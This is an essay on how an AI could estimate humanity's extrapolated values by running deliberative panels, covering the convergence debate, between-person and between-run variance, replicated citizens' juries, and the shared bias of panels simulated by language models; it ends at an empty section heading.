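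The post suggests working out what humanity coherently wants today and extrapolating only that. The sampling would then be ordinary survey research, which is much easier, but any prejudice that most people share today would become the starting point for the extrapolation. A reply in the same thread objects that an extrapolated person would judge particular futures as places to live in, and might give up an ideal after seeing what it was like. That seems plausible for some ideals. A libertarian might dislike the details of a libertarian world, but someone who believes that God commands a certain way of life may not care whether it is pleasant.

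If the panel disagrees about everything, even about avoiding extinction, the problem may be the extrapolation method rather than the sample. Arbital treats such a result as a sign that the programmers chose a silly way to extrapolate people. Extrapolating a larger panel the same way would not fix this.

### The case for convergence

Michael Smith makes a well-known philosophical argument for convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). His conditions for being fully rational are much like those of idealized deliberation. As Sobel explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), a fully rational person in Smith's sense has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes imagining vividly, being free from depression and trying to make one's desires coherent. Smith argued that people have genuine reasons to act only if everyone who met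 these conditions would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given situation. Otherwise a person's reasons would depend on the desires they happened to start with, which Smith considered arbitrary.

This shows why a moral philosopher might want convergence to be true, but a planner needs evidence that it is. Smith argued from history that moral arguments have tended to produce agreement, so more argument under better conditions should produce more agreement. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls this the Historical Thesis. The obvious example is the long-term decline of support for slavery. Democracy is also so widely admired that most undemocratic governments claim to practise it.

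An analogy with beliefs supports the same conclusion. *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), a blog post on Smith's theory, argues that if we expect perfectly coherent thinkers to agree on beliefs that people can justify by thought alone, like those of mathematics, we have just as much reason to expect their desires to agree. But the analogy can also support the opposite conclusion. Two mathematicians can start from different axioms and each remain perfectly consistent, and coherence alone does not make either of them switch.

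Derek Parfit defended a similar hope in *On What Matters* (2011). He argued that nearly everyone would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and escaped distorting influences such as self-interest. He tried to explain existing disagreements by arguing that one of these conditions wasn't met. Many disputes seem to fit this explanation. For example, two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia may disagree only about what would happen afterwards, and idealized deliberation would settle that.

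Wealth might also bring people's values closer together. An extra dollar adds little to a billionaire's comfort but can still help other people, so in a very rich world even weakly altruistic people might spend most of their resources on others. Forethought finds this argument only moderately persuasive. Billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, but they give away about $50 billion. People may also have selfish wishes that never run out, such as owning more galaxies than a rival.

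### The case for divergence

Sobel replies that agreement can be thick or thin. Two people agree thickly if they both want to hear one particular Rolling Stones album very loud, and thinly if they both want to hear some music. Perhaps all rational people want to live a good life, but an AI would learn very little from this. The same trade-off affects panels, because a vaguely worded question needs fewer people but gives less guidance.

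Tastes are an easy counterexample to thick agreement, since knowing all the facts would hardly make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith answered that someone who prefers beer can agree that a wine lover has a reason to visit the wine bar, so they share a desire about what to do given a certain taste. Sobel grants that this works for tastes but not for ideals. A person who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even in a situation where they would enjoy it. Some people hold personal ideals of this kind, such as always dressing fashionably, without thinking that others must share them. Full convergence would require everyone to agree about which preferences are mere tastes and to share all their ideals. Donald Hubin was also pessimistic about Smith's hypothesis in *Converging on values* (1999).

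Sharon Street's work on the evolutionary origins of values supports a more general objection. Evolution and upbringing supply the values people start reflecting from, and people who started with different values could reach different conclusions without making any error. Street discusses imaginary people who are terrible but perfectly coherent, such as a Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. If such a person is possible, rationality alone does not guarantee convergence.

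A planner can accept that a coherent Caligula is possible and still use a small panel. Smith's thesis covers every possible rational creature, so one coherent Caligula refutes it. A sample of humanity has to represent only the people who exist, and they share an evolutionary history. σ² depends on how common Caligulas are among them, which philosophical argument cannot determine.

Forethought gives reasons to expect wide divergence among humans. Present agreement may be misleading because people with different ultimate aims want the same things as means to those aims. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences both want good health. With very advanced technology, the first might favour a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would think nearly worthless. People also agree because they conform to those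 around them. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Even people who accepted the same moral theory might disagree about its details. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two classical utilitarians who both want to maximize pleasure. They would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has had yet. If there are no objective moral facts, it is hard to see why different people would settle each of these points the same way after reflection. In a 2011 forum discussion of CEV, Brian Tomasik accepted that people's underlying values are mostly similar but thought small differences could produce opposite results. He knew some people who cared only about reducing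 suffering and others who cared only about spreading life.

Objective moral facts would not guarantee convergence. People might come to believe the truth about morality and still not want to act on it, just as many now believe they ought to give more to charity and don't. Answers to "What is right?" and "What do you want?" could therefore have very different variances, and an AI that asked the panel only one of these questions might misjudge how far people agree.

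Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, writes that the route he took in 1994 "leads to a dead end". He now starts from what it is to be an agent, and still concludes that all agents are subject to the same moral requirements. If he is right, there may be a correct answer for a panel to find. Whether actual people would find it and want to act on it is an open question.

People's reflected values seem more likely to diverge on the details of an ideal future and to converge on broad protections such as not killing everyone. That favours planning for a shared core of values, with panels large enough to reveal where agreement ends.

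### Agreement between people and agreement between runs

Both sides mostly discuss whether different people would reach the same values (the between-person variance σ²), rather than whether the same people would reach the same values each time they deliberated (the run variance τ²). A low σ² does not imply a low τ², or vice versa.

Forethought compares reflection to a partly random walk. People who start in the same place and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. If they walk separately, the distances between them grow, and so does σ². If they walk as a group, they stay close together but the group may end up almost anywhere, so τ² grows instead.

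Suppose the verdict is a percentage and the AI must estimate its average over possible runs to within 3 points, with 95% confidence. The next table shows one way to reach that precision in each combination. Each panel contains different people and deliberates once.

| | Runs agree (τ = 0.5 points) | Runs differ (τ = 10 points) |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree (σ = 2 points)** | One panel of 2 | 43 panels of 10 |
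| **People differ (σ = 20 points)** | One panel of 192 | 60 panels of 10 |

When people agree and repeated deliberations also agree, as Smith's original theory would predict, almost any panel is adequate. When people differ but repeated deliberations agree, a larger panel solves the problem, as in an ordinary poll. When both differ, the AI needs many people and many separate deliberations, because enlarging a single panel soon stops helping.

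The remaining combination is the most misleading. Nearly everyone drives on the left in Britain and on the right in France. A survey in either country would find almost complete agreement without revealing that the other custom was possible. After a long deliberation, members of a panel might likewise agree completely on something they would have rejected if the deliberation had begun differently. Adding people to that panel would only make the agreement look better supported.

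History gives the same kind of evidence, because it has happened only once. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread in a single wave that could have turned out differently. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. Widespread support for democracy today is therefore some evidence that σ² can fall but very weak evidence that τ² is small, and Smith's historical argument needs both.

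Path dependence can also affect people who reflect alone. Someone who reads a brilliant defence of selfishness before reading any good argument for altruism might finish with different values from someone who read them in the opposite order, even if both eventually read everything. The AI could extrapolate each person several times to see whether two people's results differ more from each other than each person's own results differ between runs.

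Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, made an objection to CEV that mainly concerns differences between simulated runs. He argued that any prediction of the future is a probability distribution, and that there may be no single collective volition that applies across all the possibilities. He also found it hard to imagine convergence, however powerful the AI was, because the laws of physics are not settled. His point about probability distributions is a serious objection to acting on one simulated run. But an unpredictable future need not make every value unpredictable. We can safely predict, for example, that people fifty years from now will not want to starve.

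Yudkowsky replied to such worries that the word "coherent" does not promise that a person's extrapolated volition will be coherent. His rule of leaving options open also applies where a volition has "multiple attractors", meaning several stable endpoints. He did not mind if different starting procedures led to different final ones, provided that each led to a good place to live. On this view, if 43 verdicts are incompatible constitutions, the AI could look for what they have in common, or perhaps accept any one of them if all are good, but it should not average them. Accepting any one of them makes a large τ² harmless, but only if someone can tell that every endpoint is acceptable without having seen them all.

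### Whether deliberation brings people closer

Deliberative polls measure a modest version of convergence between people. In the two international polls that Goyal and colleagues analysed, disagreement shrank on most questions, typically by 10% or less.

If every round of deliberation removed 5% of the remaining variance, 45 rounds would remove 90% of it, and the panel could be a tenth of the size. If each round added 5% instead, the variance would double in about 14 rounds, until it reached whatever limit the scale allows. A single round cannot show which will happen. The first discussion might clear up most of the factual misunderstandings and leave conflicts of ideals that more discussion does not reduce. Disagreement might also grow in later rounds, because people need time to notice how much their principles differ.

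An AI could investigate this by extrapolating the values of the same few hundred people, each separately, to one year of reflection, then ten, then a hundred. If their disagreement kept falling, a small panel would look increasingly adequate for the full extrapolation. If it fell and then rose, as the random-walk picture suggests it might, a panel that seemed larger than necessary after ten years could be too small for the values people would hold later.

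### What a unanimous panel proves

Two people who still disagree after full and accurate extrapolation are enough to disprove complete convergence, but proving it is much harder. If a share d of humanity would dissent from some proposition, the chance that n randomly drawn people all agree with it is (1 − d)<sup>n</sup>. This equals 5% when d is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So if all n people agree, the AI can be 95% confident that less than 3/n of humanity dissents, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

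| Panel, all in agreement | Dissent could still be as high as | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.1 billion |
| 100 | 3% | 240 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 24 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.4 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 24,000 |

A unanimous panel of 1,000 is strong evidence that a majority agrees, but it could miss a group as large as the population of Australia. To be 95% confident that nobody on Earth dissents, the AI would have to extrapolate 95% of humanity, since a single dissenter's chance of being on the panel equals the share of humanity on it.

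A planner who starts out fairly confident of convergence still faces this limit. Suppose the planner gives even odds to complete convergence and to a world where one person in a million dissents. A unanimous panel of 1,000 is almost equally likely in both worlds, so it changes the odds by only 0.1%. Whether this matters depends on what the dissenters want and how strongly. The AI can probably ignore them if they would only have preferred a slightly different rule, but 24 million dissenters would be too many to ignore if the rule would ruin their lives.

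The rule of three also assumes independent answers, so it applies when the AI extrapolates each person separately. If 1,000 people deliberate together and all agree, their agreement could count as little more than one observation.

When people do not all agree, the sample can help show whether they fall into a few camps or each reach a different endpoint. A method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's estimates the chance that the next person drawn will have a new endpoint. The estimate is the share of the panel whose endpoints appear only once. If 40 of 1,000 people have such endpoints, the chance is about 4%, so most of humanity belongs to camps that the panel has already found. If all 1,000 people have different endpoints, the estimate is 100%. The AI can then also rule out, with 95% confidence, that humanity is split into fewer than about 167,000 equally large camps,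 because with so few camps at least two of the 1,000 people would probably have matched.

### Acting only on wide agreement

A rule that requires wide agreement protects minorities, but a small panel can apply it wrongly. Suppose an AI acts when at least 90% of the panel agrees, and 88% of humanity would agree. A panel of 100 will approve the action about 33% of the time, a panel of 1,000 about 3% of the time, and a panel of 10,000 almost never. If 92% of humanity would agree instead, a panel of 100 will wrongly block the action about 18% of the time, and a panel of 1,000 about 1% of the time.

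The AI can make wrongful approval rarer by setting a higher bar for the sample than for humanity. To keep the risk below 1% whenever true agreement is under 90%, a panel of 100 must show at least 97% agreement. An action that 95% of humanity supports would then pass only about a quarter of the time. A panel of 1,000 needs only about 92% agreement and would approve nearly all such actions. Larger panels therefore mainly let the AI act on more of what people agree about without taking greater risks with minorities.

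When the AI checks many proposals, it must raise the bar further. If it screens a million proposals that each have 88% support, a panel of 1,000 with a 90% bar will approve nearly 30,000 of them by mistake. By the same union bound, a panel of 10,000 with a 92% bar would probably approve none.

Run variance weakens this protection if the panel deliberates together. Suppose 95% of people would agree in most runs, but in one run out of ten an early accident persuades nearly everyone to support something they would otherwise oppose. A panel of any size would approve it in that run, even if approval required 99% agreement. Requiring agreement in several independent runs would reduce the risk. If each of three separate panels had a 10% chance of the same accident, all three would go wrong only once in 1,000 times.

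## Measuring how much the verdict varies between draws

To use the formula for a panel that deliberates together, σ²/n + τ², a planner needs to know the two variances, and the examples so far have used assumed values. An AI could estimate them by repeating the deliberation with new people, with the same people, or with both.

### Several panels on one question

The simplest procedure is to draw several separate panels of the same size, give them the same question and briefing, keep the panels from communicating with each other, and compare their verdicts. The sample variance, s², is the sum of the verdicts' squared distances from the average verdict, divided by one less than the number of panels. It estimates the sum σ²/n + τ², but not the two terms separately.

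Suppose five panels would reserve 22%, 25%, 27%, 31% and 35% of the world's resources for future generations. The average is 28%, the standard deviation s is 5.1 points, and the standard error of the average is 5.1/√5, or 2.3 points. Five panels give only a rough estimate of s, so a 95% range has to extend 2.8 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. That range is 28%, plus or minus 6.3 points.

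The next table shows how rough the guess is, at 95% confidence, if verdicts follow a bell curve.

| Panels | True standard deviation may be | Standard errors each way for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 times s | 12.7 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 times s | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 times s | 2.3 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 times s | 2.0 |

Two panels give almost no information about the spread of verdicts. If one chose 27% and the other 28%, the true standard deviation could still be as high as 22 points. Estimating the standard deviation to within 10% takes about 190 panels.

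Yes-or-no verdicts carry even less information. If 70% of all possible panels would say yes, two panels will agree 58% of the time, so their agreement is weak evidence of a stable verdict. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of panels that would decide otherwise is 78% after two agreeing panels, 45% after five and 10% after thirty.

Since a constitution has no variance in the ordinary sense, the AI could instead compare particular features of the panels' constitutions, which is in effect what Manfred does by falling back on the properties of the output. It could also show each panel the others' constitutions and ask which ones it would accept. If two constitutions look very different but both panels would accept either one, the difference matters little.

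### Running the same people again

The AI can't tell how much of the spread comes from τ² by running separate panels; it has to have the same people deliberate again without remembering the first time. A simulation can restore each member to their state before the discussion, change a minor detail such as who speaks first, and start again. Because the membership stays the same, the variance of the verdicts estimates τ² alone for that panel. τ² may differ between panels, so the AI should rerun several.

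The estimate of τ² depends on what the AI varies between runs. If it varies nothing, a deterministic program will return the same verdict every time and the estimate will be zero. If it rewrites the whole briefing for each run, the estimate may be very large. Somebody has to list in advance the incidental details that ought not to affect the verdict, and the estimate covers only the variation they cause.

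With living people, researchers have come closer to this than one might expect. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, reconvened the same online juries on similar cases but changed the names under which the members appeared to each other, so that they did not realize they had met before. According to the legal news site JD Supra, 1,403 people took part in 259 trials. (Two of the three researchers had already used the method in Whiting, Blaising and colleagues (2019), *Did It Have To End This Way?*, to ask whether teams fall apart because of who is in them or because of how their work together unfolds.)

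Hu and colleagues found that juries were as consistent as individuals, although they had expected early interactions to send the same jury in different directions. Combining the members' views without discussion made the results less consistent. Part of the reason was group polarization, since discussion hardened the opinion that most members held at the start. This fits an old finding, repeated in *Evolutionary game model of group choice dilemmas on hypergraphs* (2021), that trial juries usually adopt the view of their initial majority. If idealized deliberation worked the same way, τ² would be small and the draw would almost entirely determine the verdict. A given panel's verdict would be repeatable, but a panel that happened to start with 55% in favour might end near 100% every time.

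*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) studied court decisions about releasing defendants on a personal bond. Most judges treated pairs of similar cases alike only 60% to 80% of the time, and the decision also depended heavily on which judge got the case. Because similar cases are not identical, some of the inconsistency within each judge must come from real differences between the cases, which makes the judges look less consistent than they are. A simulation avoids this problem by repeating exactly the same question.

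Rerunning from a saved state can also show why a panel agrees. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), AI judges assessed whether candidate answers were correct, and most of their disagreement disappeared after one round of debate. The experimenters then reran the debate from the judges' first verdicts, using fake peers whose verdicts were random and whose reasons were empty templates. The random verdicts were "correct" 82% of the time, as often as the real ones. The fake peers still produced most of the convergence, so the judges had mostly been following each other's votes, and the arguments had little effect. People may conform less than these systems do, but an AI could run the same check on a simulated panel before treating the panel's unanimity as a result of reflection.

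### Splitting the variance

The AI runs each of several panels several times to estimate both parts at once. Here are invented verdicts, in percent, from three panels of 60 people.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 22 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Panel B | 31 | 27 | 32 | 30 |
| Panel C | 28 | 24 | 29 | 27 |

The variances within the three panels are 4, 7 and 7. Their average, 6, estimates τ², so τ is about 2.4 points. The variance of the three panel averages is 9, but this includes some variation between runs. Each average covers three runs, so that variation contributes τ²/3, or 2. Subtracting the 2 leaves 7 for σ²/n. Since n is 60, σ² is 420 and σ is about 20 points.

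The planner can now predict the effect of a larger panel. One run with 60 people has a standard deviation of √13, or 3.6 points. Quadrupling the panel to 240 reduces this to only 2.8, because τ² accounts for 6 of the 13 and a larger panel does not reduce it. Three panels are far too few for a real estimate. The subtraction can even give a negative number, which means only that the draw's contribution cannot be distinguished from zero. Two runs each of 50 panels would be much better.

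If run 2 starts from the same conditions in every panel, for example with the same topic first, the AI can also compare the columns, which average 27, 25.7 and 28.3 here. If starting with that topic always lowered the verdict, every panel that did so would share a bias. Organizers who give all their panels the same agenda cannot detect such a bias, so the AI has to vary the agenda.

### What one panel can reveal about itself

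Repeating a deliberation takes a lot of resources, so one might instead estimate the error from a single panel using the *bootstrap*, a common statistical method. From a panel of n people, a computer draws n names at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the result for this artificial panel. It does this thousands of times and measures how much the results vary.

The bootstrap works well for separate extrapolation. Resampling the 400 library answers from the first section, of which 57% were yes, would give a standard error of about 2.5 points, the same as the formula gives. The bootstrap is more useful for results that have no simple formula, such as the winner under STV. It cannot include the rare, passionate objectors whom a lottery missed.

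With joint deliberation, resampling people's final opinions misses τ². If a speech in the first week shifted everyone's view, every resampled panel consists of people who heard that speech. For a panel of 1,000 with σ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the bootstrap gives a standard error of about 0.032, but the verdict's true standard deviation is 0.105. A range that should be right 95% of the time would be right only about 45% of the time. If the discussion ends in complete agreement, the bootstrap gives a standard error of zero.

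Final opinions alone seldom show how people came to share them. *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations* (2017) examines whether an observer can distinguish influence from independent agreement, and finds significant correlations between jurors' decisions in a large body of jury data. A bootstrap treats such correlated opinions as independent.

The remedy is to resample people as they were *before* the discussion and have each new panel deliberate from scratch. This captures both variances, but it needs a full simulation for every resample. It also puts copies of the same person on one panel, where they might back each other up, and leaves out about 37% of the original members.

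The *jackknife*, an older method that leaves out one person at a time, overestimates the variation if the panel deliberates again after each omission. Removing one person in 1,000 should barely change the verdict, so the jackknife scales up the differences it finds. This scaling also multiplies the run variance by about n. In the example with 1,000 people, the estimated standard deviation would be about 3.2 instead of 0.105.

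### One large panel or ten small ones

If it is possible to recruit 1,000 people, splitting them up reduces the error as well as revealing it. With k equal panels, the average verdict has a variance of σ²/1,000 + τ²/k. The number of people fixes the first part, and the number of separate discussions fixes the second. For σ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the standard deviations are:

| Panels | People in each | One panel's verdict | Average verdict |
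|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.110 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.141 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.245 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.332 | 0.033 |

Averaging ten panels of 100 cuts the error by more than half. Going from ten panels to a hundred reduces it much less, because the average's error can't fall below 0.032, the error for 1,000 independent people.

However, the typical verdict may change with panel size, as in the example of the rare argument, and so may τ. Suppose the typical verdict of 1,000 people together is the right one and that of 100 people is off by some amount b. The ten small panels then have an expected squared error of 0.002 + b², compared with 0.011 for the large panel. The large panel has the smaller expected squared error once b exceeds about 0.095, which is less than a tenth of the standard deviation between individuals.

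A simulation can also run the same 1,000 people together ten times and average the results. This gives 0.045, exactly as accurate as ten panels of 100, without making the groups smaller, but it takes ten times as much deliberation. With the same amount of deliberation, the AI could run ten panels of 1,000, each with different people, and reach 0.033, so reruns make sense mainly when building a model of a new person takes a lot of resources.

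The average may also be a verdict that no panel would accept. If five panels want a world government that collects 10% of income and five want one that collects 80%, the average is 45%, which the first five might consider tyrannical and the other five might consider too little to fund their projects. The AI could ask the panels about the compromise before adopting it.

### Duplicate citizens' juries

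A citizens' jury is a panel of typically 12 to 25 people who hear witnesses and discuss a policy question for a few days. Organizers have sometimes run the same process more than once.

In February 2019, two juries of 18 people met for five days each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, to consider whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made them less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that both juries had the same programme, materials and facilitators. In four scenarios, jurors chose between three systems. System A fully explained its decisions but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as the expert and partly explained its decisions, while system C was more accurate than the expert but explained almost nothing.

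The two juries voted similarly on diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients and dealing with offenders. In the two medical scenarios, 64 of the 72 votes were for the most accurate system. The juries differed on screening job applicants, where the Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems and 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose B.

If all 36 had voted independently and the lottery had only split them into two groups, a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time. Across four scenarios, the chance of at least one such difference is about 8%. Two juries are too few to show whether the gap came from luck, a local difference, or the effect of spending five days with different people.

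Besides the draw, the juries differed in city and in recruitment, since Coventry also advertised on a volunteering website. Other errors could have affected both juries equally. Most jurors in both had answered an advertisement on a job site, and the organizers then selected among the applicants to match the census. Even if the juries had agreed perfectly, that would not have shown that people who never look at job advertisements would agree with them.

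Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018) ran an earlier pair of juries, both from Greater Manchester, for *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*. Each jury had 17 members, heard the same five witnesses, and considered whether a health service body should create new research records from patients' files. The first jury said yes by 17 to 0 and the second by 13 to 4. Both preferred an opt-out system to an opt-in system, by 16 to 1 and 12 to 5. They gave very similar reasons, above all public benefit, but the second jury was more cautious.

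The juries also said which of seven kinds of organization should have access, and their majorities agreed on five. The first jury would have admitted local authorities planning care homes and a private firm comparing deaths after surgery, with 10 votes in favour of each, but the second would have refused both, with 6 votes in favour of each.

Jurors also answered these questions at the start, and their initial answers show roughly where the two disagreements came from. On the private firm, the juries began with 5 and 1 in favour, and each gained five. The gap of four was there from the beginning, so it seems to come from the draw. On local authorities, they began with 4 and 6 in favour. The first jury gained six supporters and the second gained none overall, because three jurors switched each way. That gap opened during the process, so it seems more like run variance, although the two juries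 may have contained people who were open to different arguments. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

A third pair met for four days each in Manchester and York and judged eight possible uses of anonymous health data. *Commercial use of health data* (Tully, Hassan and colleagues, 2019) reports these numbers of people, out of 18, who found four of the uses acceptable before and after deliberating.

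| Use of the data | Manchester | York |
|---|---|---|
| Helping paramedics recognize strokes | 15 → 17 | 15 → 18 |
| Finding frail elderly patients who need care | 16 → 9 | 14 → 13 |
| Training software to diagnose sepsis | 8 → 15 | 5 → 15 |
| Helping a health club identify members at risk | 5 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

The frailty example stands out because discussion turned half of the supporters away in Manchester, while the votes in York hardly changed. But over all eight uses, the juries differed by an average of 1.5 votes both at the start and at the end. Randomly dividing 36 independent voters with the same final opinions into two groups would produce an average difference of about 1.6. These juries therefore give no sign of a large τ², though a modest one could easily go undetected with only two juries.

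The York jury met a week after the Manchester one, and some of its members thought the exchanges between witnesses sounded "rehearsed". The witnesses had already been through them in Manchester. When a real process is repeated, the later runs are rarely quite independent of the first.

Three juries on windfarms in Scotland in 2013 and 2014 disagreed far more. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues measured jurors' support for wind power on a scale from −12 to 12 in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (2021).

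| Jury | Jurors | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream | 15 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh | 14 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| Aberfeldy | 18 | 4.3 | 2.3 |

At the start, the variance of the three jury averages was 3.8. Random draws from one population would produce a variance of about 2.4, estimated by dividing the variance within each jury by its size, so the starting averages are not unusual. At the end, the variance was 32.4, and random draws alone would produce 1.9. The remaining 30.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.5 points, about as much as individual jurors differed within a jury. If all of it were τ², a jury would count for about one independent person.

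The variation between the juries' results doesn't reflect sampling error alone, because Thompson and colleagues chose the towns for their differences, and residents of one town are not a random draw from Scotland. Aberfeldy had a large windfarm nearby, Helensburgh had a controversial proposal for one, and Coldstream had neither. Helensburgh also had a nuclear submarine base that employed many local people. Two of the five witnesses were different in Coldstream. In Helensburgh, most of the recruits who failed to turn up had been moderate supporters of wind energy, and the one juror who favoured windfarms reported feeling like "the only one". Most of the fall there happened while jurors were listening to witnesses, before the formal deliberation began. The study still shows how far apart panels can end up when they start from roughly similar opinions.

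### What to do when panels disagree

The right response depends on the source of the variance, since larger panels reduce only the part that comes from the draw. If most of the disagreement comes from differences between runs of the deliberation, the AI may have to accept that the question has no single answer.

Averaging the panels' verdicts is the natural choice when the verdict is a quantity and people could accept a value in between. When the verdict is a choice between options, the panels can vote. Poama and Bloks, in *Multiple Juries*, propose replacing one large jury with several small ones that deliberate separately and then decide by majority or supermajority. They worry that members of large juries may repeat what others say instead of forming their own judgment. If each panel has a 70% chance of reaching the more typical verdict, a majority of nine panels will reach it 90% of the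 time, and a majority of 25 panels 98% of the time.

Voting by panel can produce a verdict that most panelists oppose. If six panels approve a plan by 51 to 49 and four reject it by 80 to 20, it passes with the support of only 386 people out of 1,000. Counting individual votes avoids this, but it gives a panel that became unanimous by accident more weight than one that remained divided.

Combining the panels' verdicts by majority vote on each clause can produce a result that no panel chose, as with the clause-by-clause voting discussed earlier. Suppose one panel wants a world court funded by a new tax, another wants the court funded by cutting armies, and a third wants no court, no tax and no cuts. Two of the three panels support the court, but two oppose the tax and two oppose the cuts, so the combined verdict creates a court with no funding.

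A more cautious AI could act only on shared conclusions. In the patient records example, it would create the records, let people opt out and keep insurers away from the data, but leave the question of local authorities open. Both juries appealed to public benefit but voted differently on that question, so their similar reasons would not have settled it.

Requiring every panel to agree becomes too strict as panels are added. If each panel has a 95% chance of approving a good clause, all ten will approve it only 60% of the time, but at least nine will approve it 91% of the time. A bad clause that each panel has only a 10% chance of approving has practically no chance of passing under either rule, so allowing one panel to dissent adds very little risk.

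The AI could also draw more panels, but it must decide in advance when to stop. Suppose opinion is exactly balanced, and the AI checks after each of ten equal batches of panels whether a 95% range excludes a tie. If it stops the first time the range does, it will declare a false winner about 19% of the time, compared with 5% with a single check. Widening the range to 2.8 standard errors on either side at each check keeps the total risk below 5%. The AI must also count every panel, because anyone who could discard panels could choose the verdict.

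A two-stage rule that Charles Stein published in 1945 avoids repeated checks. The AI estimates the standard deviation from a first batch of panels, then uses that estimate to calculate how many panels it needs in total. If the verdicts of ten panels of 100 have a standard deviation of 0.14 and the AI wants the average to within 0.05, it needs 41 panels, which means running 31 more.

The last option is to *stop without a verdict*. This is close to Yudkowsky's proposed rule for an early AI, which "does not guess" when the extrapolation is too chaotic. He wanted such a failure to be visible and safe, but gave no threshold for "too chaotic". Replicate runs would measure the variation between draws, which could be compared with a threshold if one were set. A single run might end in a confident verdict with no warning that other draws could give a different one.

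His rule does not fit every kind of disagreement. Spread corresponds to a large τ² or to ignorance about individuals, but ten tiny panels may disagree only because they are tiny, and giving up would then be premature. The test could also miss muddle if every panel reached the same self-contradictory conclusion.

Yudkowsky holds that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. In his example, if people's distant future selves had an 80% chance of placing huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, that would not justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake. It would probably justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Similarly, if eight of ten panels reached a strange conclusion, an AI could take a middle course. It would not impose the conclusion on anyone, but it would avoid doing anything that made the conclusion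 impossible to follow later.

### If all of humanity deliberated

Even a deliberation by all eight billion people would be only one of many possible runs. Yudkowsky wrote that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might affect humanity's ultimate destiny. He joked that he would roll thirteen dice to choose the program's random numbers and then auction them off.

Suppose τ is 0.1 for humanity too, and that panels of 1,000 have the same typical verdict as humanity. The difference between the verdicts of two separate deliberations by all of humanity would then have a standard deviation of 0.141. For one deliberation by humanity and one by a random panel of 1,000, the standard deviation would be 0.145. The panel's verdict would therefore predict humanity's verdict almost as well as a second deliberation by humanity would. This result depends heavily on the two suppositions, and the evidence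 on group size from the earlier sections is too thin to support either.

When the verdict is a number, the average over runs is a better-defined target than the verdict of one particular deliberation by all of humanity. Even a perfect estimate of the average would miss that single verdict by about 0.1, but no such deliberation will take place, and it is hard to see why one imaginary run should have more authority than the others. For a constitution, the target might be the set of provisions that nearly every run includes.

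The end date of the deliberation is another choice. Hibbard objected that collective volition seems to assume a final state of human development, when history so far looks like a process without an end. If he is right, a verdict after 200 years of reflection might differ from one after 100 years even if nothing else changed. Ten panels that all stopped after 100 years could agree closely even if their verdicts would have changed later, so an AI would have to let some of them continue to find out.

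## Simulated participants and the errors they share

Drawing thirty panels, or running each of fifty panels twice, is hardly practical with living people. Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, estimates that one fairly representative panel would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He calculates that a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) could simulate dozens of hours of discussion for about a dollar, even in 2023. That would make a simulated panel of a million people affordable, and its sampling error on a yes-or-no question would be at most 0.05 percentage points.

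But if all million people come from one model, anything the model misunderstands about people affects all of them at once.

### What a larger simulation cannot remove

Suppose 60% of humanity would say yes to some question after reflection, but the model would arrive at 66% if it simulated everybody. Errors specific to individuals, such as misreading someone's attitude to risk, cancel as the panel grows. The shared six-point error remains as a bias, b, so the expected squared error is b² + σ²/n.

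The next table shows the results for separate extrapolation. Total error is the square root of the expected squared error, in percentage points. The last column gives the effective sample size, which here means the number of real people, drawn at random and read perfectly, who would give the same total error.

| Simulated people | Sampling error | Total error | 95% range contains the truth | Effective sample size |
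|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 76% of the time | 41 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 2% of the time | 63 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 6.0 | practically never | 66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 6.0 | practically never | 67 |

The effective sample size can't exceed σ²/b², which is 67 here. Matching the 1,067 real people of the earlier sections would require a model error of about 1.5 points. Adding simulated people beyond the first thousand mainly narrows the calculated range, which makes it more misleading.

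Repeating the draw does not reveal the shared error, because two simulated panels of 10,000 would usually agree to within about a point, and both would be six points too high. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found this pattern in surveys of computer security professionals, where repeated runs of the same model agreed with each other more than with the human experts.

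### Leike's proposal

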